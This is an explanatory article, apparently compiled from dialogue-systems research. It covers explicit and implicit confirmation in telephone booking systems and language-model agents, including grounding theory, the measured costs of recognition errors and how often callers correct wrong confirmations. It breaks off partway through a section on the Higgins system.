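# Explicit and implicit confirmation before consequential actions, from telephone dialogue systems to language-model agents

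## What are explicit and implicit confirmation, and why does a dialogue need them?

A confirmation is a turn in a conversation where a computer system tells the user what it has understood, so that the user can correct it. In explicit confirmation, the system waits for the user to say yes before acting on its understanding. In implicit confirmation, it carries on and treats its understanding as correct unless the user objects. Both terms come from research on spoken dialogue systems, the programs that let callers book trains or ask about buses by telephone. Much of that literature uses the term "verification" instead of "confirmation". Designers of language-model agents that can buy, cancel and book on a person's behalf now face the same choice between explicit and implicit confirmation.

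### One request, four answers

Suppose a caller tells a railway's booking line, "I'd like a ticket to Amsterdam", and the system's best guess is that the caller said "Rotterdam". The system can then proceed in four ways.

| Response | What the caller hears next | What happens to the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | "Where are you leaving from?" | It stays, and the caller has no sign of it |
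| Implicit confirmation | "To Rotterdam. Where are you leaving from?" | It stays unless the caller objects |
| Explicit confirmation | "Do you want to go to Rotterdam?" | It waits for an answer, and a "no" removes it |
| Rejection | "Sorry, I didn't catch that. Where do you want to go?" | It goes, and the caller has to say the city again |

The responses require different amounts of work from the caller. Stoyanchev (2012), in *Error Handling in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, notes that users must repeat the whole utterance after a rejection, answer a simple yes or no to an explicit confirmation, and respond to an implicit one only if the system was wrong. If the system had correctly guessed "Amsterdam", accepting it silently would have been quickest, and rejecting it would have discarded a correct result.

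If the system silently accepts "Rotterdam", this is a misunderstanding, because the system treats a wrong interpretation as correct. In a non-understanding, the system reaches no interpretation, or none with high enough confidence to use. Skantze (2007) points out in *Miscommunication and error handling* that the listener notices a non-understanding at once but may not discover a misunderstanding until several turns later, if ever.

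A system can reject an utterance without apologising. In an earlier experiment, described in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze had eight people guide eight others around a simulated campus. The guides could not hear their partners and had to read a speech recogniser's output, which got about 42% of the words wrong. They seldom misinterpreted an utterance. When they could not understand one, they said so only about a third of the time; otherwise they carried on with the directions or asked a question about the route. Asking these questions helped the guides understand what their partners said next, whereas admitting the failure left the partners feeling less successful. The study was small and limited to route-finding, where a guide can often work out the situation from context, while a booking line has less context to use.

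Telephone systems face this choice at every turn because they work from guesses. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into its most likely string of words and attaches a confidence score, a number, usually between 0 and 1, that indicates how likely the result is to be correct. A raw score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of being right. Another component searches the words for values to fill slots, the blanks that the system must complete before it can do anything useful. The bus-information system in Stoyanchev's examples has slots for place, route and time. A dialogue manager then picks a response, commonly by comparing the score with fixed cut-offs. It accepts results with the highest scores, confirms the next band implicitly and the one below that explicitly, and rejects those with the lowest scores. Setting the cut-offs according to the harm each mistake does is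 a separate problem. Any cut-off produces some false acceptances, in which the system uses a wrong interpretation, and some false rejections, in which it discards a right one.

A ticket also has several details, and a system can confirm them one at a time or together. A final confirmation is one explicit confirmation of all the details just before the action: "Amsterdam, Friday at 9.10, one adult, 39 euros on the card ending 4417. Shall I book it?" This is the caller's last chance to correct a mistake without having to change a booking. But the caller has to keep many details in mind, and a bare "no" does not identify which one is wrong. People on the telephone tend to confirm a few details at a time. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) reproduce a recorded exchange in which one speaker gives the address "forty-nine Skipton Place", the other repeats "Forty-one", and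 the first corrects the number before they continue. They connect this habit with the limits of immediate memory.

### Grounding

The theory behind confirmation comes from the study of human conversation. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) objected to the assumption, shared by most models of conversation at the time, that whatever a speaker says to a listener automatically becomes common knowledge between them. The listener may be distracted, or may mishear "she's leaving" as "she's sleeping". The two therefore have to establish that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose, a process called grounding.

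Clark and Schaefer describe two phases in establishing that an utterance has been understood. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the two clear up any trouble. In one of their recordings, a man asks how much time a colleague named Norman gets off. The listener says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the listener answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". On their account, the man had not succeeded in asking the question until the listener had heard the repetition and shown that they had heard it. The answer is further evidence of understanding. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown the man that the question had been misunderstood. "Acceptance" here means accepting that an utterance has been understood, not agreeing to what the speaker wants.

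The listener's evidence can take five main forms, which Clark and Schaefer grade roughly from weak to strong:

1. continued attention;
2. starting on a relevant next contribution, such as an answer;
3. an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh";
4. a demonstration of what the listener took the speaker to mean, such as a paraphrase;
5. a display, which repeats some or all of the speaker's words.

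On this scale, silent acceptance gives the caller only a relevant next contribution. Implicit and explicit confirmation both give a display, which can be identical in wording, but they differ in the response they require from the caller. Skantze observes that saying "OK" instead of either would be useless for catching errors, because the caller would not learn which city the system has stored.

Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, questions the scale on two points. The first is that a demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, since a listener can repeat words without understanding them. If a user asks for a table "the day after tomorrow", repeating that phrase shows only that the system received the words, while "Thursday 12 March" shows which day it will book. The second is that a relevant next contribution may show only that the speaker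 is oblivious to the earlier utterance. Traum proposes asking whether the contribution would have been just as relevant if the earlier utterance had never occurred. "Where are you leaving from?" fits equally well after "Amsterdam", after "Rotterdam" and as the first question of the call, so by this test it gives the caller almost no evidence of what the system understood.

The grounding criterion is the amount of evidence of understanding that the parties need for their current purpose. In Skantze's example of a call to a travel agency, the agent repeats "Paris" back to the customer because a ticket to the wrong city is a serious matter, but the customer does nothing to show that the agent's name has registered. People need more evidence when they are uncertain or when a mistake would be serious, and less when the evidence takes more effort to give. Two parties can also have different criteria.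 Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches a five-year-old to work a machine and keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied.

People do not always give the strongest evidence, because it takes effort. Under Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, the parties minimise the work that both do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. This principle replaces older accounts in which speakers aimed for the least effort that would get an utterance understood. A speaker who begins a clumsy description and lets the listener finish it may save time for both. By the same principle, a booking line should minimise the total effort of the prompt, the caller's reply and any repair that follows, rather than just the length of its own prompt.

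Traum offers a formula for the usefulness of an act of grounding, as a first attempt:

usefulness = grounding criterion × (groundedness after the act − groundedness before it) ÷ cost of the act

Groundedness has no established unit, so the formula can guide reasoning but can't produce actual numbers. It does explain why confirming everything is a poor policy. If the caller has already spelled out the city and heard it repeated, another question adds almost nothing to groundedness, so its usefulness is close to zero however much the ticket costs.

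The medium also affects how often people ground each other's contributions. Traum reports that over 93% of substantive turns in one set of spoken problem-solving dialogues drew a response that did some grounding, compared with 41% of communications in a mystery-solving task. That task took place in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard, where what people wrote stayed in view. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but Traum attributes more of the gap to the media than to the tasks.

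### When silence is enough

Clark and Schaefer hold that every contribution needs positive evidence of understanding, and that a lack of complaint is not enough. This leads to an infinite regress, because the evidence is itself something one party presents to the other. If a listener says "m" to show understanding, the speaker must show that they heard the "m", the listener must then respond to that, and so on.

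Clark and Schaefer answer that each piece of evidence calls for weaker evidence in return. In one recording, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener ends the chain with "thanks very much". Clark and Brennan add that continued attention and a relevant next turn are not separate presentations, so the chain can stop when it reaches either of them. Traum objects that evidence that keeps getting weaker must eventually shrink to nothing, and that the theory gives no way to distinguish "little or no evidence needed" from "evidence not needed". His own model stops the regress with a rule that an acknowledgement does not itself need acknowledging.

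Skantze drops the strict requirement and argues that people sometimes need positive evidence and sometimes only the absence of negative evidence, depending on the grounding criterion. A lecturer does not need constant signs of attention from everyone in the hall, and people send email without waiting for proof that it arrived. They watch instead for signs of failure, such as a sleeping listener or an error message from the mail server. This seems to describe ordinary talk better, and implicit confirmation depends on it being right. The system says "To Amsterdam", which is positive evidence, and then counts the caller's failure to object as the final step.

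That final step is weak because silence is informative only to the extent that users would have objected to an error. Traum notes that such a verification works as an acknowledgement if it is correct and as a request for repair if it is not. Only the request for repair needs a response from the user, and the system cannot know which of the two it has produced. Suppose a system has the right city in 90 calls out of 100, and callers never object to a correct confirmation. If they object to every wrong one, all the calls that pass in silence are correct. If they object to only half of the wrong ones, 95 calls pass in silence and 5 of those have the wrong city. The share of wrong confirmations that users notice and correct is called the catch rate, and it need not be high. In the earlier study, Skantze expected that users would probably signal a misunderstanding, "but not always".

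For silence to count as confirmation, the user must also have a chance to object. "To Amsterdam. Where are you leaving from?" gives the user that chance because the system has not yet bought anything, whereas "I'm booking your ticket to Amsterdam now" gives the user little chance to object. In conversation, people can usually go back and repair something they had treated as settled, so it is reasonable to let small doubts pass. This is less reasonable when the system is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, because correcting the mistake later won't recover the money.

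### Understanding a request and having permission to act

Clark's *Using Language* (1996) describes communication as a ladder of joint actions, each depending on the one below. Skantze combines this with a similar scheme by the linguist Jens Allwood and colleagues, and names the levels contact, perception, understanding and acceptance. The listener must attend to the speaker, perceive the words, understand the proposal and accept it. Allwood and Ahlsén (1999) describe feedback similarly, but distinguish between a listener signalling that they are able to continue and signalling that they are willing to.

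An exchange in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) illustrates how communication can fail at each level. Alan asks Beth whether she was there when they erected the new signs. If she had not been attending, she might have said "What?" If she had missed a word, she might have asked "Did what to the new signs?" She actually asks which signs he means, because she has not fully understood the question. She could also have understood it but refused to answer, by saying "I'll never tell". Success at a higher level is evidence of success at the levels below it, so when Beth finally answers "no", Alan can infer that she attended, heard and understood.

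A booking can fail in the same places. The line may be dead. The recogniser may output "Rotterdam" for "Amsterdam". It may recognise "next Friday" correctly, but the phrase could mean either of two dates. The train may also be full. Skantze doubts that this last kind of failure is miscommunication, and that seems right, since a system that replies that it sells no tickets to Paris has understood the request.

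The user first proposes something to the system, but before spending any money, the system should propose a specific purchase that the user can accept or decline. Checking that a request was understood is therefore separate from getting permission to act, even though a "yes" can do either. A caller who says yes to "Did you say Amsterdam?" has confirmed the city but may only be comparing fares. If the system asks "Shall I go ahead?" without stating the city, date and price, a yes gives permission but doesn't confirm any of those details. A final confirmation can do both with one answer, provided that it states what is about to happen and the user takes it in.

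An agent can also lack permission when it has fully understood a request. For example, a customer asks an agent to cancel a telephone contract, and the agent identifies the right contract and date. The customer has forgotten that cancelling early carries a 60-euro fee. They may refuse once they are told about it, but a confirmation that only repeats the request ("You want to cancel your contract?") would not include the fee.

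Axelsson et al. (2022) apply Clark's and Allwood's ideas to robots, virtual agents and chatbots, where the human and the machine each need feedback from the other. In a language-model agent, the model receives the text of the conversation and a description of the software functions available to it. It can reply in words or produce a tool call, a structured request that other software runs before returning the result to the model. A call to a booking function, for instance, might have the destination, date and payment card as its arguments. These arguments hold much of the information that slots held in older systems, but they normally arrive without a confidence score, and the model can fill in a date that the user never gave. When the user types, the system doesn't have to recognise speech, so errors of perception largely disappear, but errors of understanding remain. Some tool calls only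 look things up, while others are consequential actions, which change something outside the conversation and are hard or impossible to reverse. Confirmation has to come before the software runs a consequential call, because afterwards an objection can only start a second transaction, such as a request for a refund.

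## What did recognition errors cost telephone dialogue systems?

Suppose a telephone system mishears a caller's destination and replies, "To Rotterdam. Where are you leaving from?" A caller who notices the error loses a turn or two correcting it, while one who misses it may end the call with the wrong train times. Deciding whether a confirmation is worth an extra turn requires some estimate of both losses.

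An early measure was how long an error went unnoticed. *The cost of errors in a spoken language system* (Hirschman and Pao, 1993) found that users detected a misunderstanding in the next turn in over 85% of cases. Detection took an average of 1.25 turns in a system that misunderstood 21% of sentences, and 1.33 turns in one that gave the same kinds of response but misunderstood 35%. It took only 1.19 turns in a system that misunderstood 25% of sentences but gave different feedback, so detection time depended on feedback as well as accuracy. The measure doesn't include the work of correcting the error.

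Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later used regression to estimate the full effect of errors on a call. They counted the errors in each recorded call, scored how well the call went, and calculated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

### Lost efficiency in the Communicator

Carnegie Mellon's Communicator was a telephone system for planning air travel, hotels and car hire. In *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2002) reproduce a call in which the system asked for the caller's name and recognised the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller wanted Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller said "neither", had to answer again and chose Georgia, but soon gave up and started over.

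They quantified such errors using 134 calls with 2,561 utterances, mostly from callers who were following set scenarios. They scored each call by its efficiency, defined as the number of correct details the system took from the caller minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of turns. If a caller asks to fly from Pittsburgh to Boston and the system accepts "Pittsburgh to Austin", that turn gains one correct detail and one wrong one, for a net score of zero, the same as if the system had rejected the utterance.

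The regression gave these costs:

| What the system did | Cost in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong interpretation that contained details it could use | 2.12 |
| Rejected a correct interpretation | 1.33 |
| Rejected a wrong interpretation | 0.56 |
| Accepted a wrong interpretation with no usable details | 0.48 |

If the share of turns with harmful false acceptances rises by 10 percentage points, efficiency falls by about 0.21 details per turn, from an average of 0.71. That is 1.6 times the drop caused by the same rise in false rejections. Bohus and Rudnicky first treated all false acceptances alike and found almost no difference between their effect and the effect of false rejections (1.46 against 1.44). The gap appeared once they separated out the harmless false acceptances, where the system found nothing to act on and told the caller that it had not understood.

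The final model accounted for 94% of the variation in efficiency between calls. Part of that close fit arises because the score and the error rates come from the same labels and the same decisions to accept or reject. The researchers' predictions of whether callers completed their task fit the data poorly, and only 35 calls had satisfaction ratings. The figures are best read only as estimates of how much recognition errors reduced conversational efficiency.

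Bohus and Rudnicky then used these costs to look for the best rejection threshold, the confidence score below which the system should discard an utterance. They found no clear best value, because total cost was nearly constant for thresholds from 0, where the system rejects nothing, to 0.5. An earlier paper on the same work, *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001), reports that the two kinds of error "surprisingly" trade off equally over a wide range.

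This work supports both the claim that false acceptances cost more than false rejections and the claim that the balance between them hardly matters. The first concerns the cost of a single error, and the second concerns the total cost of all errors at each threshold. Raising the threshold turns some false acceptances, which cost 2.12 each, into correct rejections, which still cost 0.56 each. Each such change reduces the total by 1.56, but each correct utterance rejected along the way adds 1.33. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the total only if it prevents more than about 85 false acceptances for every 100 correct utterances it rejects. In the Communicator, these reductions and increases roughly cancelled out over the lower half of the threshold range.

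Bohus and Rudnicky attributed this mainly to the system's design. The Communicator made relatively few errors, and a caller could replace a wrong city just by saying another one. In calls with low error rates, the best threshold was zero. They expected false acceptances to do more harm in systems where users had to undo a mistake before going on, and more harm for a command than for information the user could overwrite. They could not test this with their model because it treated an error as equally harmful at every point in the call.

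### Failed calls in RoomLine and Let's Go

In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) measured how often callers to two systems got what they wanted. RoomLine reserved conference rooms on the Carnegie Mellon campus, and its data came from 46 people working through set scenarios. Let's Go gave bus times to the public in Pittsburgh outside business hours, often to people calling from the street. After exclusions, 81% of 411 RoomLine calls and 56% of 432 Let's Go calls succeeded.

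Because a call either succeeds or fails, Bohus used logistic regression, which models the odds of success:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a − b × M − c × N

P is the probability of success, M is the share of the caller's turns that the system misunderstood, and N is the share that ended in non-understanding. The lower half of the table shows probabilities calculated from the fitted equations.

| | RoomLine | Let's Go |
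|---|---|---|
| Constant (a) | 3.79 | 4.37 |
| Cost of misunderstandings (b) | 11.28 | 9.29 |
| Cost of non-understandings (c) | 4.36 | 8.17 |
| Predicted success with M and N both at 10% | 90% | 93% |
| Predicted success with M at 20%, N at 10% | 75% | 85% |
| Predicted success with M at 10%, N at 20% | 86% | 86% |

In RoomLine, misunderstandings were about 2.6 times as harmful as non-understandings, while in Let's Go the two were nearly equally harmful. Bohus suggests that confirmation explains the difference. Let's Go explicitly confirmed every piece of information, so it asked the caller about a wrong value straight away. RoomLine didn't always do so, and a wrong value could go uncorrected until it was harder to fix. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two systems also had different tasks, callers and line quality. Nobody varied the confirmation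 policy while holding the rest constant.

The estimates are also correlations. A noisy line can both cause misunderstandings and make the caller give up for other reasons, so removing the misunderstandings might raise success by less than the equation predicts.

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, an earlier analysis of the RoomLine data, Bohus and Rudnicky used only the 205 usable calls from the half of the experiment in which the system chose at random how to respond to a non-understanding. They estimated that misunderstandings did 2.24 times as much harm as non-understandings, close to a rule of thumb among designers that they do twice as much. Callers still had about a 90% chance of success when non-understandings occurred in up to 10% of turns, but only a 52% chance when they occurred in 30%.

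Recognition errors affected some callers more than others. Over the whole RoomLine experiment, the recogniser got 19.6% of words wrong for native English speakers and 39.5% for non-native speakers. Native speakers succeeded in 85% of their tasks, compared with 44% for non-native speakers.

Speech recognition was the main source of errors in both systems. In RoomLine it accounted for 84% of misunderstandings and 62% of non-understandings. The other errors arose when callers asked for something the system could not do or used phrasing outside its grammar, or when the system misjudged where their speech ended and cut it off. Yet the share of misrecognised words did not improve Bohus's predictions once the model included misunderstandings and non-understandings. Misrecognised words therefore seem to have mattered only when they made the system misunderstand the caller or fail to understand at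 all.

Errors also slowed the calls that succeeded. In a later experiment with RoomLine, Bohus modelled the number of turns callers needed to complete a task. In his model, every extra 10 percentage points of misrecognised words was associated with about 14% more turns.

### A rejection threshold for each kind of question

During the experiment, RoomLine rejected any utterance with a confidence score below 0.3. In the half of the experiment with randomly chosen responses, this raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns, and about 40% of the rejected utterances were correct. With a single threshold, the system also applies the same standard to every utterance, even though a mistake about the date may matter more than one in the caller's opening request.

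In *A Principled Approach for Rejection Threshold Optimization in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky proposed estimating the costs separately for different points in the conversation. Bohus's thesis gives the full results for RoomLine. The system had 71 dialogue states, and 449 calls were too few to estimate the costs for each one, so Bohus sorted the states into three groups by the kind of question the system had just asked. Bohus then used logistic regression to relate task success to the average number of correct and wrong details the system accepted per turn in each group, simulated different rejection thresholds on the recorded calls, and chose the one with the highest predicted benefit.

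| Question | Benefit of a correct detail | Cost of a wrong detail | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no ("Do you want a reservation for this room?") | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Specific value ("Starting at what time do you need the room?") | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

The harm from a wrong detail outweighed the benefit of a correct one only for specific values, which were the dates, times and room features that decided whether the caller got a suitable room. The system should have been much stricter with these values than it was. After an open question, it should have accepted everything.

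The threshold for open questions was zero partly because of a fault in the confidence scores. Bohus had trained the scoring model on earlier calls, in which long utterances were often requests that RoomLine couldn't handle, so the model gave long utterances low scores. Participants in the experiment mostly gave long answers that the system understood correctly, but it wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances after open questions, compared with about 2% elsewhere. A better scoring model might have justified a threshold above zero.

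For yes-or-no questions, the threshold made little difference between 0 and 0.6, because most answers received high scores. The data do not establish that a system can safely act on a doubtful "yes". The estimated cost of a wrong answer was 0.62, with a standard error of 1.32, which is compatible with no cost and with a cost nearly as high as that of a wrong date or time. The yes-or-no group also mixed answers that committed the caller to a reservation with answers that only narrowed the search. For open questions, too, the cost of a wrong detail was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

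Using recorded calls, Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise task success from 82.8% to 87.2%. Bohus notes that confirming this would take another experiment, because callers might behave differently once the system rejected different utterances. Repeating the analysis with the length of successful calls as the outcome produced the same three thresholds.

### Why errors came in runs

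One recognition error often led to another, which an average effect per error does not show. Levow (1998), in *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog*, studied SpeechActs, a Sun Microsystems prototype that let people use email, calendars and stock quotes by telephone. Recognition failed with probability 0.16 after a correct recognition and 0.44 after an error. If the higher figure held throughout a run of errors, about one error in five would be followed by at least two more. At a constant 0.16, about one in forty would be.

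Levow illustrates such a run of errors with a caller who asks for the price of AT&T shares and is given the price of Hewlett-Packard. The caller repeats the request twice and gets Data General, then Hewlett-Packard again. The caller then tries "American Telephone and Telegraph", which the system fails to recognize at all.

Callers most often corrected SpeechActs by repeating themselves, which leaves many causes of failure in place. If the recogniser confuses "AT&T" with another company's name, or handles the caller's accent badly, the same words are likely to fail again. Some of the difference between 0.16 and 0.44 may therefore have nothing to do with how callers react to errors, because difficult words, voices and telephone lines produce clusters of failures by themselves.

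After an error, callers also tended to slow down, pause more and pronounce words with exaggerated care, as they might for someone who is hard of hearing. Levow explains that this speech, though it would have been clearer to a person, was harder for recognisers of the time to match, because their models included the expected length of each sound and they penalised any interpretation in which the sounds lasted too long.

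Data from TOOT, a telephone system for train times, partly support this explanation. In *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts examined 152 calls by 39 students. They heard over-careful speech in 52% of corrections and only 12% of other turns. The system misrecognised 70% of the over-careful corrections, compared with 52% of other corrections. But about four in ten of the misrecognised corrections did not sound over-careful. Some of these differed from ordinary turns in measurable ways, such as length and loudness, that listeners had not noticed. Litman and colleagues also cite evidence that newer recognisers recognised over-careful speech better.

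Trying again did not help TOOT's callers. On average, the system got 43% of the relevant information wrong in a first attempt at correction, 57% in a second, 63% in a third and 51% in a fourth, and few runs of corrections lasted much longer. Rewording did not help either, since TOOT recognised straight repetitions better than paraphrases.

The system's response to one failure could make another less likely. RoomLine had ten responses to a non-understanding, and Bohus and Rudnicky counted how often it correctly understood the caller's next turn after each. It did so 34% of the time after asking the caller to repeat, 49% after asking the caller to rephrase, and 64% after dropping the question and asking a different one. The last result agrees with Skantze's finding that human guides did better when they carried on with the task than when they announced that they had not understood. A system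 can switch questions only if it has another way to reach the same goal, and it must still learn the date before it can book a room.

After a misunderstanding, the system may also fail to detect that the caller is correcting it. Of more than 7,700 utterances to SpeechActs, only seven contained an obvious signal such as "no" or "I meant". Levow describes a system that interprets a request as "Delete message two", after which the user says "Delete message EIGHT". If the system treats this as a new request, it deletes message eight but leaves message two deleted, so the user loses a message as well as a turn. If it recognises a correction, it also restores message two, or offers to.

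### Operator transfers and wrong actions

Many companies had a person who could take over after repeated errors. In a typical rule given by Bohus and Rudnicky, the system apologises and repeats its question after one non-understanding, offers more help after a second, and transfers the caller to an operator after a third in a row. Litman and colleagues suggest that a system might also summon an operator when a caller restarts the task, since TOOT misrecognised 77% of such restarts. A transfer uses the operator's paid time and may leave the caller waiting in a queue. The Carnegie Mellon cost models include neither, so they can't be used to work out how many extra confirmations are worth making to avoid one transfer.

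These studies mostly measured lost time and failed calls, not the harm done by wrong actions. The Communicator and Let's Go mainly supplied travel information. RoomLine could enter real reservations in the campus calendar, but a room reservation is usually easy to change, and the participants were booking rooms for invented scenarios. A RoomLine call counted as successful if the caller completed the scenario as instructed, so reserving the wrong room counted the same as reserving no room. For a non-refundable ticket, those two failures would have very different costs, and a threshold chosen to maximise the number of successful calls would not reflect the difference.

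## Do callers correct a wrong confirmation?

An implicit confirmation prevents an error only if callers object when it is wrong. Callers to RoomLine, the Carnegie Mellon line for booking conference rooms, corrected 90% of wrong explicit confirmations in their next turn, but only 48% of wrong implicit ones. Many of those who objected did not say "no", and speech recognisers of the time handled corrections badly.

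### How callers object

In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) examined 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. Each of 20 people made three calls to a system that used only explicit confirmation and three to one that mostly used implicit confirmation. The calls yielded 487 confirmations with replies. The researchers set aside 44 of these, including every case in which a caller accepted a wrong value, whether by accident or on purpose. The remaining 443 therefore show how callers object to a wrong confirmation, but not how often they do.

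Of these 443 confirmations, 145 contained an error. Some errors came from the speech recogniser and others from wrong defaults, such as assuming the caller wanted to travel today. Callers reacted to both kinds of error in the same way.

The researchers expected callers to put more effort into a reply when something was wrong, because the whole call could fail if the system missed the complaint. They coded each reply for positive cues (signals to go on) and negative cues (signals to go back). The positive cues were a short reply, ordinary word order, a "yes", an answer to the question and new information. The negative cues were a long reply, unusual word order ("To Amsterdam I want to travel"), a "no", silence, and repeated or corrected details.

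| Caller's reply | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Silence | 0% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| "Yes" or equivalent | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| "No" or equivalent | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Unusual word order | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Repeats a detail | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |
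| Corrects a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Gives a new detail | 11.4% | 12.4% | 53.6% | 36.5% |

Even after a wrong explicit confirmation, which is a yes-or-no question, only 57% of replies contained a "no". Many callers gave the right value without saying "no". A few said "yes" to the part that was right, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel" when the system had asked about Amsterdam Central Station.

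Nobody said "yes" after an implicit confirmation, so the system never received direct evidence that it was right. The 15.4% figure for "no" corresponds to only 4 of 26 replies. There were 29 wrong implicit confirmations, and callers said nothing after three of them.

Krahmer and colleagues attribute the longer replies to the form of the question. A question such as "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" presupposes that the caller wants to go to Winsum, so a caller who wants to go somewhere else has to reject that assumption as well as deal with the question about the day. The caller in this example wanted to go to Reuver, ignored the question and restated the journey. The system then asked about a journey to Utrecht.

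The researchers measured each cue's precision (the share of replies with the cue that followed an error) and recall (the share of errors that produced the cue). After an explicit confirmation, the best sign of an error was the absence of a "yes", with 88% precision and 94% recall. After an implicit confirmation, the best sign was a corrected detail, with 100% precision and 92% recall. A "no" always indicated an error, but it appeared in only 57% of replies to wrong explicit confirmations and 15% of replies to wrong implicit ones.

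An earlier report on the same calls, *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* by Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, also tested combinations of cues. The best rule flagged any reply that had more than eight words, used unusual word order or corrected a detail. Its precision and recall were both above 90% for each type of confirmation. These scores depend on the system identifying the cues as reliably as the researchers did from recordings, and they exclude the errors that callers accepted.

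### How many errors callers leave uncorrected

Bohus analyzed 449 calls to RoomLine, with 8,278 caller turns, and kept the accepted errors in the analysis. Annotators marked whether each value the system confirmed was right and whether the caller tried to correct it in the next turn.

Bohus also counted what he called unplanned implicit confirmations, in which a prompt happened to mention details that the caller had given earlier. For example, RoomLine might report that it had found three rooms on Monday between 2 and 4 p.m. and ask whether the caller wanted a small or a large one. The caller could then correct the day or either time, although the prompt was not meant to check them.

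| Confirmation | Number | "Yes" | "No" | Other reply | Not corrected in next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, right | 1,159 | 94% | 0% | 5% | |
| Explicit, wrong | 279 | 1% | 72% | 27% | 29 (10%) |
| Implicit, right | 554 | 30% | 7% | 63% | |
| Implicit, wrong | 229 | 6% | 33% | 61% | 118 (52%) |
| Unplanned implicit, right | 2,725 | 25% | 19% | 56% | |
| Unplanned implicit, wrong | 457 | 12% | 28% | 60% | 319 (70%) |

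Callers corrected 90% of wrong explicit confirmations, 48% of wrong planned implicit ones and 30% of wrong unplanned implicit ones. They "corrected" a value that was right in only 13 of more than 4,400 cases, so a correction was very good evidence of an error.

The lack of a correction was much weaker evidence that a value was right. Even if the system had recognised every correction perfectly and accepted only the values that callers left alone, 2% of the values it accepted after explicit confirmations would have been wrong, compared with 18% after planned implicit confirmations and 11% after unplanned ones. The error rate was lower for unplanned implicit confirmations than for planned ones because a smaller proportion of them were wrong, even though callers corrected a smaller proportion of the wrong ones.

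Some of the gap between explicit and implicit confirmation may arise because RoomLine used them for different details. It usually confirmed values explicitly if their confidence score was below 0.5 and implicitly if it was between 0.5 and 0.8, and it never used implicit confirmation for commands such as "help". It chose at random only a fifth of the time. Callers may have had less reason to correct some of the details that it confirmed implicitly.

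In *Labeling Corrections and Aware Sites in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Hirschberg, Swerts and Litman studied calls to TOOT, a telephone system for train times, and marked each turn in which a caller first showed awareness of an error. Of these turns, 89% came immediately after the error. This figure covers only errors that callers showed they had noticed, so callers could still have missed many others. Awareness could take longer when TOOT didn't confirm what it had understood. One caller asked for a Sunday train at 8.30 p.m. and found out only three turns later that the system was about to look for trains at any time on the day of the call.

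### Why callers let errors pass

Bohus examined the 118 wrong implicit confirmations that callers did not correct at once. He separated critical errors, which callers had to fix to complete their task, from errors that made no difference to it. For instance, a wrongly recorded request for a whiteboard did not matter if the caller only needed a room on Friday morning.

Of the 118 errors that callers first let pass, 61 were critical and 57 were harmless. Callers corrected 47 of the critical errors later in the call, about three-quarters, but only 2 of the harmless ones. The 14 critical errors they never corrected contributed directly to failed tasks. Bohus concludes that callers act strategically and make corrections only when they need to.

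The counts support this conclusion, but they do not show why callers waited to correct the 47 critical errors. Some may have missed the error at first, and others may have noticed it but answered the system's next question anyway. Waiting did little harm in RoomLine as long as the caller corrected the error before the system made the reservation.

Some callers may not know how to object. In one of the Dutch calls that Krahmer and colleagues describe, a caller asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system asked what time they wanted to travel on July 12. The caller said nothing. The system apologised for not understanding and repeated the question with the same wrong date. Krahmer and colleagues suggest that the system should have switched to confirming the date explicitly.

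In most of the 29 cases where RoomLine's callers left a wrong explicit confirmation uncorrected, the caller ignored the question and tried to change the subject.

People also differ in how readily they comment on what a system says. In *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus*, Bell and Gustafson studied 33 people who searched for flats in Stockholm using AdApt, a partly simulated system. They looked for unprompted feedback, such as "that's good" or "that's not quite what I asked about". Such feedback appeared in 18% of all utterances, but the rate for individual participants ranged from 0% to 70%. About a quarter of the participants gave it in at least half their turns, and another quarter rarely or never did.

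These differences did not correlate with people's experience of computers or dialogue systems. Bell and Gustafson did not measure how often each person corrected errors, but their results suggest that a caller's silence is better evidence that a confirmation was correct if the caller comments on almost every turn than if the caller never does.

### Confirmations that callers did not recognise

Callers may also fail to realise that the system is asking them to check something. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, analysed a test of Higgins, a Swedish system that guided pedestrians through a simulated city. Higgins had to work out where users were from their descriptions of their surroundings. If a user mentioned a red building, the system could confirm the colour implicitly ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?") or explicitly ("Red?").

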